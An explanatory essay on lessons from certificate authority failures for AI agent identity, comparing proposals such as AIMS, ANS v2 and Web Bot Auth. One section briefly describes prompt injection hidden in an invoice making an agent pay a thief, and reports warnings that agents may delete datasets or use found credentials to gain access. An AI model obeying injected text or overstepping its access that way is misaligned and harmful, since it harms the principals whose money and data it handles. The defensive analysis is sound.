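# Lessons from certificate authority failures for building identity infrastructure for AI agents

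## How web certificates work, and what AI agents change

A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that checks who controls a website and then signs a digital certificate linking the site's name to a cryptographic key. Browsers have relied on these certificates since the mid-1990s. Since then, attackers have broken into CAs, CAs have broken their own rules, and some bad certificates have not been withdrawn in time. Companies have now begun to run AI agents, programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions through tools and online services. The operators of those services need to know which agent is calling and who is responsible for it, so standards bodies and vendors are designing identity systems for agents. CAs and browser makers have already done much of the work that such systems involve, often badly at first. They have had to decide whom to vouch for, whom to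 trust to do the vouching, and how to withdraw that trust.

### One browser, one bank

Suppose a customer types her bank's address, bank.example, into a browser. The browser connects to a machine but cannot yet tell whether it belongs to the bank. A tampered Wi-Fi router in a café could answer in the bank's place. TLS, the protocol behind the "https" in the address, lets the browser check this before she enters a password.

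The bank's server holds a key pair, two mathematically linked numbers called the private key and the public key. The private key stays on the server and, unlike a password, is never sent over the network. Anyone may have the public key. The server uses the private key to compute a signature, a number that depends on both the key and the message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key. When the browser connects, the server signs data that includes a fresh random number from the browser, so an impostor can't reuse a signature recorded from an earlier connection.

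This shows that the machine holds a particular private key, but not that the key belongs to the bank. To show that, the server sends its certificate, a small file in the X.509 format containing the domain name, the public key, a start and end date, and a CA's signature over all of it. To check the signature, the browser needs the CA's public key, which comes in another certificate. Zeltser's *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model* describes a design in which a root CA vouches for an intermediate CA, which vouches for the site. The browser follows this chain upward until it reaches a root certificate on a list that came with the browser or the operating system. A root CA signs its own certificate, so the browser trusts it only because the maker of that software chose to put it on the list.

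Before signing a certificate, a CA usually checks only that the applicant controls the domain name. Let's Encrypt's *How It Works* describes the steps at a large non-profit CA that automates the whole process. A program on the bank's server creates an account key pair and requests a certificate for bank.example. The CA responds with a challenge, such as placing a file at a certain path on the site, and then tries to fetch the file from several points on the internet. The fetch has to be unencrypted, so an attacker who controlled one route could fake the answer, but faking it on several routes is much harder. If the file is there, the program sends the public key it wants certified, signing the request with both the matching private key and the account key. The CA verifies both signatures and issues the certificate.

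This test shows only that the applicant controlled a domain name on a certain day, not that the applicant is a bank. A fraudster who registers bank-login.example can pass it, and the browser, following its rules, will accept the resulting certificate. The real bank also cannot protect itself just by choosing a careful CA, because any CA on the browser's list can sign certificates for almost any domain. Zeltser recounts that attackers who broke into the Dutch CA DigiNotar in 2011 used a fraudulent certificate for Google's domains to intercept Gmail traffic in Iran.

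The browser also compares today's date with the dates in the certificate. The maximum lifetime has fallen from 60 months in 2012 to 200 days in 2026, and by Zeltser's account it will drop to 100 days in 2027 and 47 in 2029. Expiry limits the damage from a stolen key, but revocation is faster. The bank reports the theft, and the CA adds the certificate to a published list of certificates that browsers should refuse. In practice, browsers have mostly accepted the certificate when they could not fetch its revocation status. This practice, known as soft-fail, is a large part of the reason for the shorter lifetimes. Before loading a page, Chrome and Safari also require proof that the certificate appears in a transparency log, a public record that outsiders can search for certificates that should not exist.

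### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

The rules come from the CA/Browser Forum (2013), which began in 2005 as a voluntary group of CAs and browser makers. In 2007 it adopted guidelines for "extended validation" certificates, which require more checks on the applicant's identity than the file test above. It remains an unincorporated association, and its browser members include Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. Its main product is the Baseline Requirements, which govern how a CA must validate applicants and what it may sign. Members amend them by ballot several times a year. The Forum has "no enforcement power", according to *What are the Baseline Requirements?*, a guide from Sectigo, a CA bound by these rules.

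Browser and operating system makers enforce the rules through their root programs, the processes by which they decide which CAs their software trusts. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires every CA on Chrome's list to follow the Baseline Requirements and adds stricter rules of its own. A CA stays on the list as long as Google judges, at its "sole discretion", that the CA's value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk of keeping it. To avoid breaking websites immediately when it removes a CA, Google can set a cut-off date, after which Chrome rejects the CA's new certificates but accepts older ones until they expire.

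Two entries in Mozilla's public bug tracker show how strict root programs can be. Firmaprofesional, a Spanish CA, reported that seven of its CA certificates broke a Chrome rule that each root be used only for website certificates. It chose not to ask for an exemption and accepted a cut-off of 30 September 2026. Let's Encrypt (2026) reported itself for missing a deadline to update its own policy document with a statement of adherence. Neither report describes an attack or a fraudulent certificate. Root programs can be this strict because a CA that Chrome does not accept has little to sell to website owners.

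### What an agent's credential could name

Suppose the customer tells an AI agent to pay an invoice, and the agent connects to the bank. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines this kind of agent by a loop in which a language model plans a step, the software around it carries out the step with a tool, and the result goes back to the model, which plans the next step. So nobody has specified in advance exactly which requests the bank will receive.

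A web certificate has one obvious thing to name, the domain. An agent's credential (a signed statement, tied to a key, that the agent presents to prove who it is) has at least four candidates:

- The operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs the agent and answers for it. Here it might be a company that sells a bookkeeping service. If money goes missing, this is the name the bank wants.
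- The software version: a particular model with particular code and instructions around it. If one version turns out to have a dangerous flaw, the bank may want to refuse every copy of it, whoever runs it.
- The running copy, the single process that the operator started at 10:02 for this invoice. If an attacker takes over that copy, the bank needs to stop it without shutting out ten thousand healthy ones.
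- The principal, on whose behalf the agent acts. Here it is the customer, whose account the money leaves. A firm that runs an agent on its own accounts is operator and principal at once.

The US standards agency NIST faced these distinctions when it began working on agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), asks the public whether the data in an agent's identity should be fixed or change with the task. It also asks whether that identity should be tied to specific hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how to bind it to a human identity. The answers depend on which of the four the credential names. For example, an operator's name may stay the same for decades, but a running copy's identifier may be valid for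 only one invoice.

In its reply, the identity vendor SpruceID argued that an agent should have a persistent identifier that traces back to a responsible legal person, and separate permissions that expire with the task. That seems sensible, but SpruceID would also tie the identifier to the agent's hardware and software, which operators change often.

### How agents prove who they are today

Ordinary deployments are far from this. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post of 27 August 2026 by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes one common pattern, in which people give the agent their own password. The bank then sees a normal login by the customer. Because it cannot tell the agent from her, it cannot set tighter limits for the agent, and if the agent pays the wrong account, the bank's records will show that she did it. This is a serious defect in finance and health care, where institutions must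 be able to prove afterwards who authorised what.

Developers tend to use an API key, a long secret string that a program sends with each request. This is often the fastest way to get a prototype working, but anyone who holds the key can use it. NIST notes that such keys do not prove identity, give broad access to the service, and are often stored unprotected in configuration files and logs. The bank's server proved that it held its private key without revealing it, whereas an agent reveals its API key with every request. Long-lived access tokens have the same problem, although they can carry some limits on use.

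Other agents run on an employee's own computer under the employee's account and inherit all of the employee's permissions. Requiring a person to approve each step may be a weak safeguard here. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that people who face too many requests learn to click "allow" without reading.

They think most of the tools for doing better already exist. OAuth 2.0 lets a user delegate limited access without sharing a password. SPIFFE gives running programs cryptographic identities. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a private key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. In September, NIST (2026) also finalised its guidance on protecting tokens. The post draws on conversations with industry and on comments on the concept paper, which received over 600 formal responses according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Because it gives no figures,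 the post is decent evidence that the bad habits are common but poor evidence of how common they are.

A bank dealing with a stranger's agent gets less help. Booth and colleagues limited the NCCoE's demonstration project to agents inside an enterprise and left external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. The project was still at the planning stage in November 2026. According to the August post, companies have little or no control over the identity of a consumer's agent. The problem is also unsolved among organisations that share an owner. In PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the official Doug Cossa said that the US government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity.

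### Where the comparison with websites weakens

When the customer opened the bank's page, the browser checked the server's identity, but when an agent connects to the bank, the bank must check the agent's identity. Today's web certificates will not support this. Under Google's policy, website certificates issued from 15 March 2027 under the roots Chrome trusts may only identify servers. Other certificates can identify the connecting party, but Chrome's policy does not govern them. The browser passes them on, and each server applies its owner's policy.

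Agents can also be very short-lived. Even the 47-day certificates of 2029 will outlast by far an agent that exists for the few minutes it takes to pay an invoice. This helps in one respect, because a credential that dies with its task hardly needs revoking. But it raises the volume enormously. *Let's Encrypt*, a paper by that CA's builders, counts 538 million certificates issued between late 2015 and January 2019. An operator that started a million agents a day, each with its own credential, would pass that total in under 18 months. And by the time anyone notices that an issuer gave a credential to the wrong agent, the agent may have done its work and gone. (Some agents do run for months, so a system has to handle both.)

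An AI agent may well start other agents and lend them its authority, which a website does not do with other websites. The bookkeeping agent might start a second agent to read the invoice, and that agent might call a third, run by another company, to convert the currency. If the third agent then contacts the bank, the bank needs to know that the chain began with the customer and that no agent in it has gained powers the previous one lacked. Forkast (2026) reported that no standards body had ratified a way to track this as of mid-2026. The CA chain looks similar, but it shows who vouched for a key, not how much money the key's holder may spend.

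That points to what I would call the deepest difference if it were not so easy to miss in practice: agents act.

A bank's website mostly answers requests, so once the browser has confirmed which server it has reached, the customer can judge the rest. An agent also moves money and deletes files, and confirming its identity doesn't make those actions safe. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that agents given broad access may try unexpected routes to a goal, delete whole datasets along the way, or use credentials they come across to gain more access. Someone could also hide an instruction in the invoice, an attack known as prompt injection, and the agent might follow it and pay a thief. The credential would still correctly identify the agent's operator, software version, running copy and principal. The bank would know whom to call afterwards, but only a separate check on the payment could have stopped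 it.

Agents also change who decides which issuers to trust. On the web, a few browser and operating system makers decide this for nearly everyone, and when Google sets a cut-off date for a CA, up-to-date copies of Chrome apply it automatically. With agents, gateways admit or refuse calls to a tool or service, and every bank, shop and software company can run its own. Reid and colleagues sort agent deployments by how much common governance they can assume: one organisation may control every agent, several may share agreed rules, or agents may meet on public infrastructure with no central authority, where the deploying organisation's own controls have the least reach. In that open setting, a bank that stops trusting an issuer protects only itself. An airline or payroll firm will keep admitting agents with that issuer's credentials until it learns of the problem and changes its own list.

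## The proposals for giving agents an identity

A furniture maker's purchasing agent needs to order 4,000 hinges. It finds a supplier that the company has never dealt with, and the supplier's own agent handles quotes and orders. Before the purchasing agent pays a deposit, it has to verify that the sales agent belongs to the supplier. The supplier needs a company to invoice and some reason to think that this company authorised the order.

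Several groups have designed credentials for meetings like this one. Their designs differ in what information the credential contains, who signs it, who can revoke it and how much of this outsiders can see.

The proposals also differ a lot in how finished they are. Most are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. A draft expires after six months unless its authors renew it. If an IETF working group adopts a draft, the group takes over the text and can rewrite it. Adoption means the group has committed to working on the idea, which is well short of approving it as a standard. A company can also launch a service before any standard exists, as the domain seller GoDaddy has done.

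### AIMS: an agent as one more program to identify

Companies already give identities to workloads, the programs that run on their servers. A payroll program, for instance, has to prove its identity to the database it reads. The Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) extends this practice to agents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) treats an agent as one more workload and proposes no new protocol. Its six authors work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. In IDPro's *Assembly Required*, one of them recalls that every new proposal for agent identity seemed to reinvent token formats and other machinery that already worked at very large scale. The group decided to assemble existing standards instead.

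Under AIMS, the furniture maker gives its purchasing agent exactly one identifier, such as spiffe://furniture.example/purchasing. The first part names a trust domain, roughly the set of programs whose identities one organisation manages. Since anyone can copy an identifier, the agent also needs a credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. This can be an X.509 certificate or a signed token. It must carry an expiry time and should be short-lived, though Kasselman and colleagues give no figure.

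The furniture maker's own systems sign the credential. When the agent starts, a provisioning component gathers facts about the program and where it is running, compares them with the company's policy, and issues the credential if they pass. The facts can include evidence from hardware, but AIMS doesn't require any particular kind. The component can check again at each renewal, so the company can withdraw the agent's identity by declining to renew the credential. Kasselman and colleagues offer this as an alternative to explicit revocation. For faster action, a service can subscribe to security warnings, such as a notice that a session has ended. When it receives one, it must stop accepting the affected tokens.

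The language model must never have access to the credential. The software around the model holds it, so a prompt injection in the supplier's reply can't make the model reveal it.

When the purchasing agent contacts the sales agent, the two can use mutual TLS, in which both present certificates and prove that they hold the matching keys. But if a proxy stands in front of the supplier's systems, it ends the encrypted connection and opens a new one, so the sales agent can no longer identify the caller from the connection. The purchasing agent can instead sign each request, and the signature travels through the proxy with it.

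This identifies the caller. AIMS leaves decisions about what the caller may do to OAuth. An authorization server, the system that makes those decisions, issues the agent an access token, which is separate from the credential described above. The token names the operator's agent and, in a different field, its principal, the user or system on whose behalf it acts.

Buying from another company adds a step. The purchasing agent first exchanges its current token for a signed grant meant for the supplier's authorization server, then presents the grant there and receives a token that works on the supplier's ordering system. This is sensible between companies that already trust each other's servers, but no such trust exists with an unknown supplier. Minutes of the IETF's July 2026 meeting record a separate draft on how one organisation could look up another's trust domain, which is out of scope for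 the underlying WIMSE architecture. Organisations currently arrange this between themselves by other means.

AIMS requires no public record. Each deployment must keep tamper-evident logs of which agent asked for what, on whose behalf, and whether the system allowed it. These logs are the company's own audit records, so outsiders have no list of the furniture maker's agents to consult.

AIMS has gone further at the IETF than the Agent Name Service described below. At the July meeting, the working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) considered a request to adopt it. Most speakers supported adoption, including Nick Steele of OpenAI, a co-author. One participant objected that the draft conflated definitions, another asked whether agents and workloads could be kept apart, and a third said later in the session that she did not think all agents were workloads. The group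 adopted the draft, and by 9 September a working-group document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, had replaced the version by Kasselman and colleagues. This section describes the July text, the last version before adoption. It was intended for "informational" status, which at the IETF ranks below a standard.

### A platform that vouches for its customers' agents

The furniture maker may instead rent its agent from a platform that hosts thousands of agents for many customers. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapts AIMS to this case. Carleton works at Anthropic but describes the draft as exploratory and not part of the company's plans. Many sections of the draft are still placeholders.

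The problem he starts from is that outside services can't tell which of a customer's agents did what, because the agents all share a single credential. They share one because employees create agents whenever they organise a new piece of work, say one for each chat channel or software project, and these employees usually have no authority to set up credentials at the outside services the agents will use.

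Carleton's fix needs one manual step. An administrator opens the furniture maker's existing account with the hinge supplier's ordering service and records an issuer whose statements the supplier should trust. The platform operates this issuer for the furniture maker alone, and can then create agents without repeating the step. When an agent needs to place an order, the platform signs a short statement for it, which the agent exchanges for an access token at the supplier's authorization server. The server must accept an agent it has no record of if the statement comes from the listed issuer.

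The statement contains the issuer, an expiry time, an identifier that the platform never reassigns to another agent, and properties such as the agent's name, groups and roles. In Carleton's example it lasts five minutes. The supplier decides what each property entitles an agent to do, so membership of the "purchasing" group gives an agent spending power only if the supplier has attached some to that group.

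The platform retires an agent by no longer signing statements for it. The agent keeps its access until its last statement and any token obtained with that statement have expired. Carleton notes that the supplier does not yet have a way to learn that an identifier has been retired for good. The platform publishes its issuer's public keys but no list of agents. The statement is also a bearer credential in the current text, so a thief who copied it could use it until it expired. Carleton lists two ways of tying the statement to a key and has not chosen between them.

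This design would work well for the furniture maker's repeat orders from the supplier, but it would help little with the first order, because somebody has to open the account and record the issuer before any agent can call.

### Agent Name Service v2: a domain name and a version number

The Agent Name Service (ANS) is designed more directly for dealings between strangers. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) begins with a payment agent that has to decide whether to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. The paper proposes basing an agent's identity on a domain name, which most companies already own, and recording each version of the agent in a public log.

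Suppose the hinge supplier wants to register version 1.0.0 of its sales agent at orders.supplier.example. It deals with a registration authority, an organisation that checks applicants and arranges their certificates. The process has six steps:

1. The supplier submits the domain name, the version number, at least one address at which the agent answers, and a request for an identity certificate.
2. The registration authority checks that the supplier controls the domain. It uses ACME, the protocol behind the file test that Let's Encrypt runs, or a variant in which the supplier publishes a code in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of domain names.
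3. The authority obtains two certificates for the agent, or only one if the supplier already has a web certificate for the domain.
4. The authority writes the registration into a transparency log. From this point nobody can undo it, although the authority can add a later entry that revokes it.
5. The authority sends the supplier its certificates and the text of several DNS records.
6. The supplier publishes the records, which tell other agents where to find the sales agent and its log entry.

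Courtney and colleagues want the authority to process a typical registration in under two minutes, with a target capacity of 1,000 registrations an hour. That rate is far below the million agents a day imagined in the previous section, but an ANS registration covers a version of the software, and any number of running copies can share it.

#### Why there are two certificates

The first certificate is an ordinary web certificate for orders.supplier.example. A public CA signs it, and any browser will accept it. The second, the identity certificate, contains the agent's full ANS name, ans://v1.0.0.orders.supplier.example.

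A public CA could not sign the second certificate, because the CA/Browser Forum's Baseline Requirements forbid names in that form in publicly trusted server certificates. A private CA has to sign it instead. The registration authority may run that CA itself or leave it to another organisation. Browser makers' limits on certificate lifetimes don't apply to a private CA, but software doesn't trust it by default, so the furniture maker would have to install its root certificate before checking anyone's identity certificate.

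When the two agents connect, the sales agent presents its web certificate because it is receiving the call. The purchasing agent presents its identity certificate, if the furniture maker has registered that agent too. The supplier learns the purchasing agent's domain and version from that certificate. The purchasing agent learns only the supplier's domain from the web certificate, so it looks up the sales agent's log entry to find the version. It then checks that the fingerprint recorded there, a short value computed from the certificate, matches the certificate it received.

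Neither certificate names the person behind an order. If an agent acts for a human, that authorisation travels separately in a delegation token.

#### What the version number records

Courtney and colleagues worry about a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly changes its model. An ordinary web certificate stays valid through such a change. Under ANS, every change to the agent's code or configuration requires a new version number, a new identity certificate and a new log entry. If the supplier fixes a bug in version 1.0.0, it registers the fixed version as 1.0.1. If the fix makes things worse, the supplier can't return to using 1.0.0. It deploys the old code again as 1.0.2, registers that version and revokes 1.0.1. Because this would be tedious by hand, a software kit is meant to reduce the routine to one command.

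The log entry shows which version the supplier declared and when, but not whether the supplier is running that version. A supplier that changed its model without telling anyone would keep its old version number. Courtney and colleagues leave evidence about the running software to future work. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, was less careful when it announced its plans for ANS in June. It told readers they would be able to verify whether an agent's code was unchanged and what permissions it had.

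#### Bronze, Silver and Gold

The purchasing agent can choose how thoroughly to check the sales agent. The names of the three levels describe what the caller checked on a given occasion, so two callers can reach different levels with the same sales agent.

At Bronze, the purchasing agent validates the web certificate in the usual way. This adds nothing to what a browser does.

Silver adds a check through DNS. The supplier uses a standard called DANE to publish its certificate's fingerprint in DNS, and the purchasing agent compares that fingerprint with the certificate it received. An attacker who obtained a false certificate from a CA would also have to alter the supplier's DNS records. The comparison counts only if the supplier signs those records with DNSSEC, which lets others detect tampering. ANS recommends DNSSEC but also registers agents without it, and callers have to fall back to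 Bronze for those agents.

Gold also requires the purchasing agent to obtain proof that the registration appears in the log and to confirm that nobody has revoked it since. A later section covers how such proofs work and how logs go wrong. If the log doesn't respond, the purchasing agent falls back to the Silver checks and records that it did so. Bronze might be enough for ordering one box of hinges, while wiring $50,000 would presumably call for Gold.

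All of these checks concern the domain, so a fraudster's agent at a look-alike domain could pass even at Gold. Courtney and colleagues raise this problem, but their remedies are optional, such as a web certificate for which the CA has also checked the organisation, or a Legal Entity Identifier, a code from an international register of companies. They leave audits and past conduct to outside scoring services, which could read the log and publish competing ratings.

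#### Withdrawal and what the public can see

The supplier can revoke its own registration with a signed request. The registration authority must revoke it when control of the domain changes, such as when a new owner registers an agent at the same address. The authority also revokes the registration if the supplier repeatedly fails the domain check, as it would after the domain expired. The web certificate and the identity certificate come from different CAs, each with its own revocation system, and the private CA must update its published status within five minutes of a revocation. Outside monitors can compare the supplier's live DNS records with the log and report a mismatch, but they can't revoke anything.

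In a public deployment of ANS, anyone can read an agent's log entries and DNS records. ANS can also run inside one company or among a group of business partners, and then only that company or group can see the log.

#### ANS as a service and as a specification

GoDaddy already runs ANS. Its *Discover Verified AI Agents* offers a public log and a search page for registered agents. GoDaddy's public CA signs the web certificates, unless an agent's publisher supplies its own, and the ANS private CA signs the identity certificates. For domains held at GoDaddy, the company confirms ownership through the customer's account instead of the ACME challenge. Its developer documentation includes a command for revoking an agent's certificate.

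The service and the draft differ on what happens when an agent changes version. In the draft, the old and new versions both stay active until the operator retires one, while GoDaddy says a change of version requires revoking the certificate for the previous name. For the supplier, this determines whether a purchasing agent halfway through an order with version 1.0.0 can finish it after the upgrade.

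ANS v2 is an individual draft at the IETF that no working group has adopted. As of June, Courtney and colleagues had not placed it in any of the IETF's publication streams, and the April version carried an expiry date of 15 October 2026. The work has since moved to the Linux Foundation, which took ANS on as a project on 10 November, according to its release in 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service To Bring* (2026). Cloudflare, Salesforce, Cisco and Infoblox had provided statements of support in June. The project's home page, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, still labels the specifications as drafts under active development. According to Le Fil IA's *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026), a French summary written by AI, there are seven of these documents, none beyond version 0.2.0. Anyone building on ANS today should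 expect the details above to change.

### Other uses of domain names

Other proposals compete with ANS. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*, a German newsletter article, describes about half a dozen proposals for putting agents into DNS. Some only help one agent find another. Verisign, which runs the .com registry, has proposed two new types of DNS record for this. One would give an agent's address, protocol and capabilities, and the other would list the domain names that have such records.

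Groundmark, a project of former Tucows chief executive Elliot Noss, goes further and does without a central registration authority. The purchasing agent would sign its request to the supplier. The supplier would find the matching public key in a DNS record protected by DNSSEC, and the furniture maker could withdraw the key by deleting that record. A separate identity service would confirm who operates the agent and would have to disclose how it checked. Noss regards this disclosure requirement as the main difference from the competing proposals.

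DNSid, from the registry company Identity Digital, addresses a different weakness of domain names, which is that their owners can change. If the hinge supplier went bankrupt and a stranger bought its domain, the stranger could run an agent at the old address. DNSid is meant to keep the responsible party traceable when the key or the domain's owner changes.

In July, the IETF held a special session called DAWN on finding agents through DNS. By September it had not led to a working group, and participants were still discussing what such a group's task should be. Companies that sell and register domain names are behind several of these proposals and have a financial stake in them. The full title of CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* adds that the domain industry "would like to sell it".

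### Registries, richer certificates and the NANDA index

Two further proposals, by Drake and by Sharif, each change one element of the designs above.

Drake's Agent Identity Registry would divide the work of registering agents among three tiers, as the domain-name business does for domains. ICANN sets policy for domain names, a registry such as Verisign keeps the authoritative list for an ending such as .com, and registrars such as GoDaddy deal with customers. The furniture maker would register its agent through the bottom tier, much as it bought its domain.

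Sharif's agent PKI (public key infrastructure, a system of CAs and certificates) and the accompanying certificate profile keep the X.509 certificate but add a trust level and a list of capabilities. The supplier's gateway could read the purchasing agent's identity from its certificate, along with what the issuer considers the agent fit to do. AIMS and ANS leave most of that information to other documents. Since the issuer's signature covers the whole certificate, the issuer has to issue a new certificate whenever the agent's trust level or capabilities change.

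The NANDA index, which a group around Ramesh Raskar at MIT proposed in 2025, is designed for a very large number of agents whose details change often. The index holds only a small signed entry for each agent, with a pointer to a longer document called AgentFacts. That document lists the agent's capabilities and the addresses where it can be reached, along with signed statements from parties that vouch for it. The purchasing agent would look up the sales agent in the index, follow the pointer, and check the signatures. The supplier can update the details in AgentFacts without changing its index entry. The designers aim for revocation in under a second.

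### Signed requests and payment cards

Web Bot Auth is meant for cases like this one if the supplier has only an ordinary website and no sales agent. The purchasing agent signs each web request with a private key, and the request points to a directory of public keys on the domain of the agent's operator. The website fetches the matching key and checks the signature. No CA or registry has to sign anything about the agent, although an ordinary web certificate protects the directory. The supplier learns that the request came from a program whose operator controls a certain domain, but must still decide whether that operator is welcome. The operator withdraws a key by removing it from the directory.

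Web Bot Auth has its own IETF working group and is already in use. Cloudflare, which screens traffic for a large share of websites, began checking its signatures in 2025, and OpenAI signs the requests of its ChatGPT agent. WIMSE has been drafting its own way to sign web requests, based on the same HTTP signature standard. According to the IETF minutes, when a participant at the July meeting asked whether the two efforts were aligned, Yaron Sheffer, who presented the WIMSE draft, said no. A site that expects one scheme may not recognise an agent that uses the other.

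Card networks address the narrower question of whether a merchant should accept a payment that an agent has started. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, builds on Web Bot Auth. Visa approves the agent, and the agent's signed requests let the merchant recognise it and tell whether it is browsing or paying. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced earlier that year, gives the agent a payment token that stands in for the card number. The network can tie the token to that agent and to what the cardholder has allowed. If the furniture maker's agent paid for its hinges by card, either scheme would give the supplier a well-known company that vouches for the agent, but neither would help with a bank transfer.

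### The designs side by side

| Design | What the credential states | Who signs it | Who can withdraw it | What is public | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS | The agent's identifier within its operator's trust domain, tied to a key | The operator's own systems | The operator, by not renewing | No list of agents or public log required | Adopted by the IETF's WIMSE group |
| Workload Authorization Grant | The agent's identifier and properties, such as groups and roles | The platform hosting the agent | The platform, by ceasing to sign | The issuer's public keys | Individual draft, exploratory |
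| ANS v2 | A domain and a declared software version | A private CA, alongside a public CA's web certificate | The registration authority, at the operator's request or on its own finding | Log entries and DNS records | Individual draft at the IETF; Linux Foundation project; GoDaddy runs a service |
| Groundmark | A key under the operator's domain, with a separate check on who the operator is | The agent signs its requests; an identity service confirms the operator | The operator, by deleting the key | The key in DNS and the identity service's checking method | Individual drafts |
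| NANDA index | A pointer to signed facts about the agent | The index, and the parties that vouch for the facts | The index or whoever signed the facts | Index entries and public facts | Research proposal |
| Web Bot Auth | Control of a key listed on the operator's domain | The agent, with its operator's key | The operator, by removing the key | The key directory | IETF working group; in use |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | That Visa has approved the agent, and whether it is browsing or paying | The agent, with a key Visa recognises | Visa | The keys merchants need to check signatures | Payment network's own scheme, announced 2025 |

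## Deciding what a credential states, and checking it before issue

Before an issuer signs a credential, it has to decide what the credential will state about its holder and how to check that the statement is true. CAs usually certify a claim that is easy to check but gives little information about the holder, and attackers have sometimes got past that check. CAs also tried to certify a more informative claim, but the attempt failed.

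### What control of a domain proves

Most web certificates are domain-validated, meaning the CA checks only that the applicant controls the domain name. Many fraudsters pass this check. In 2017 Vincent Lynch of The SSL Store, a certificate reseller, counted 15,270 Let's Encrypt certificates with "PayPal" in the domain name. From a sample, he estimated that about 97% belonged to phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords.

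Let's Encrypt had broken no rule by issuing them. Its director, Josh Aas, had argued in 2015 that CAs are badly placed to police websites. A CA deals with a site only when it issues or renews a certificate, and the site's owner can change the content an hour later. Whoever signs an agent's credential has the same problem, since an agent that behaves well when checked may not do so the next week.

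### Why company names did not help

For an extended validation (EV) certificate, the CA also confirms that a company legally exists and that the applicant is authorized to act for it. Browsers used to show the company's name beside the web address, often in green, so customers could see whom they were dealing with.

In *Extended Validation Is Broken* (2017), the security researcher Ian Carroll described how he registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky. The well-known payments company Stripe is incorporated in Delaware, and each US state keeps its own register, so Kentucky had no reason to refuse. The CA Comodo then sold him an EV certificate in which everything was true. He spent $177 and less than an hour of his time, and Apple's Safari browser showed his visitors "Stripe, Inc" in place of the web address.

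Most people weren't reading the company name. Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2007) asked 27 people to sort real websites from fake ones and found that the EV display did not help them spot the attacks. That sample was tiny, but *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues at Google, 2019) later reported that removing the display for a large number of Chrome users left most measures of behaviour unchanged. Chrome and Firefox moved the name behind a click in autumn 2019.

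Agents might check EV certificates better than people did. Besides the company's name, an EV certificate records where the company is registered and its registration number. A purchasing agent can compare that number with the one in a contract on every connection, and Carroll's certificate would have failed the comparison. Duplicate names remain a danger for any agent that matches on the name alone, as a language model reading "Stripe, Inc" could easily do.

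Cost is another obstacle. Hardman (2024), in *Why X509 Certs Should Be Secondary Evidence of Org Identity*, argues that EV checks are expensive and certificates need frequent replacement, so nobody he knows of is seriously proposing them at scale. This is somewhat overstated, because a CA may reuse one company check for up to 398 days. His broader objection is harder to answer. The law where a company is incorporated defines its identity, which can last for decades, while a certificate is more like a business licence that needs renewing. He would have companies prove who they are with a vLEI, a signed digital form of the Legal Entity Identifier, and use certificates in a supporting role. A vLEI stays attached to the company when its keys change, but someone still has to check the company before signing one.

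### How attackers got past the domain check

A CA can confirm control of a domain by sending a code to a contact address that the owner has published in DNS. In April 2025 a researcher used this method with the CA SSL.com, publishing a contact address at aliyun.com, a webmail service run by Alibaba, for a test domain. When the researcher returned the code, SSL.com's software marked aliyun.com as validated instead of the test domain, and the researcher obtained a certificate for Alibaba's domain. Anyone with a mailbox at a webmail provider could have tried the same thing. SSL.com disabled the method and revoked that certificate and ten others affected by the flaw.

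A CA can also follow its procedure correctly and get a false answer. Some CAs used to look up a domain owner's e-mail address in WHOIS, the public directory of domain registrations. The registry for .mobi names had moved its WHOIS server to a new address and let the old server's domain expire. In 2024 the security firm watchTowr bought that domain for $20 and set up its own server there. More than 135,000 systems, including some belonging to CAs, were still sending queries to the old address. When the researchers began an application for microsoft.mobi, the CA GlobalSign offered to send the approval code to an address that watchTowr's server had supplied. They stopped there. The CA/Browser Forum then voted to end validation through WHOIS contacts by July 2025. (DigiCert's validation error of 2024 matters more for the revocations that followed, which a later section covers.)

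The third kind of attack exploits how networks find each other. Each network announces which internet addresses it can reach, and neighbouring networks mostly accept the announcement. An attacker who falsely announces a website's addresses can receive the CA's request for the test file and answer it. Birge-Lee, Sun and colleagues at Princeton attacked their own domains this way and obtained certificates from five CAs (*Bamboozling Certificate Authorities with BGP*, 2018). In February 2022 thieves used the method against KLAYswap, a South Korean cryptocurrency service. They rerouted traffic for a server that supplied some of the site's code, got a certificate for that server's domain, and sent visitors altered code that stole about $1.9 million.

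The remedy is to run the check from several places, as Let's Encrypt has done since February 2020. This works because a false announcement often reaches only part of the internet. The CA/Browser Forum made the practice compulsory for all public CAs from 15 March 2025, and since 15 September 2025 a CA must refuse the certificate if too many locations get a different result. The minimum number of remote locations was two at first and rises to five on 15 December 2026. The rule that blocks the attack came seven years after the attack was demonstrated in print, and at least one large theft happened in between.

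Checking from more locations doesn't help against false routing announcements that spread across the whole internet, because they affect every location at once. It also wouldn't have helped with SSL.com's faulty software or the abandoned .mobi server, because every location would have received the same wrong answer.

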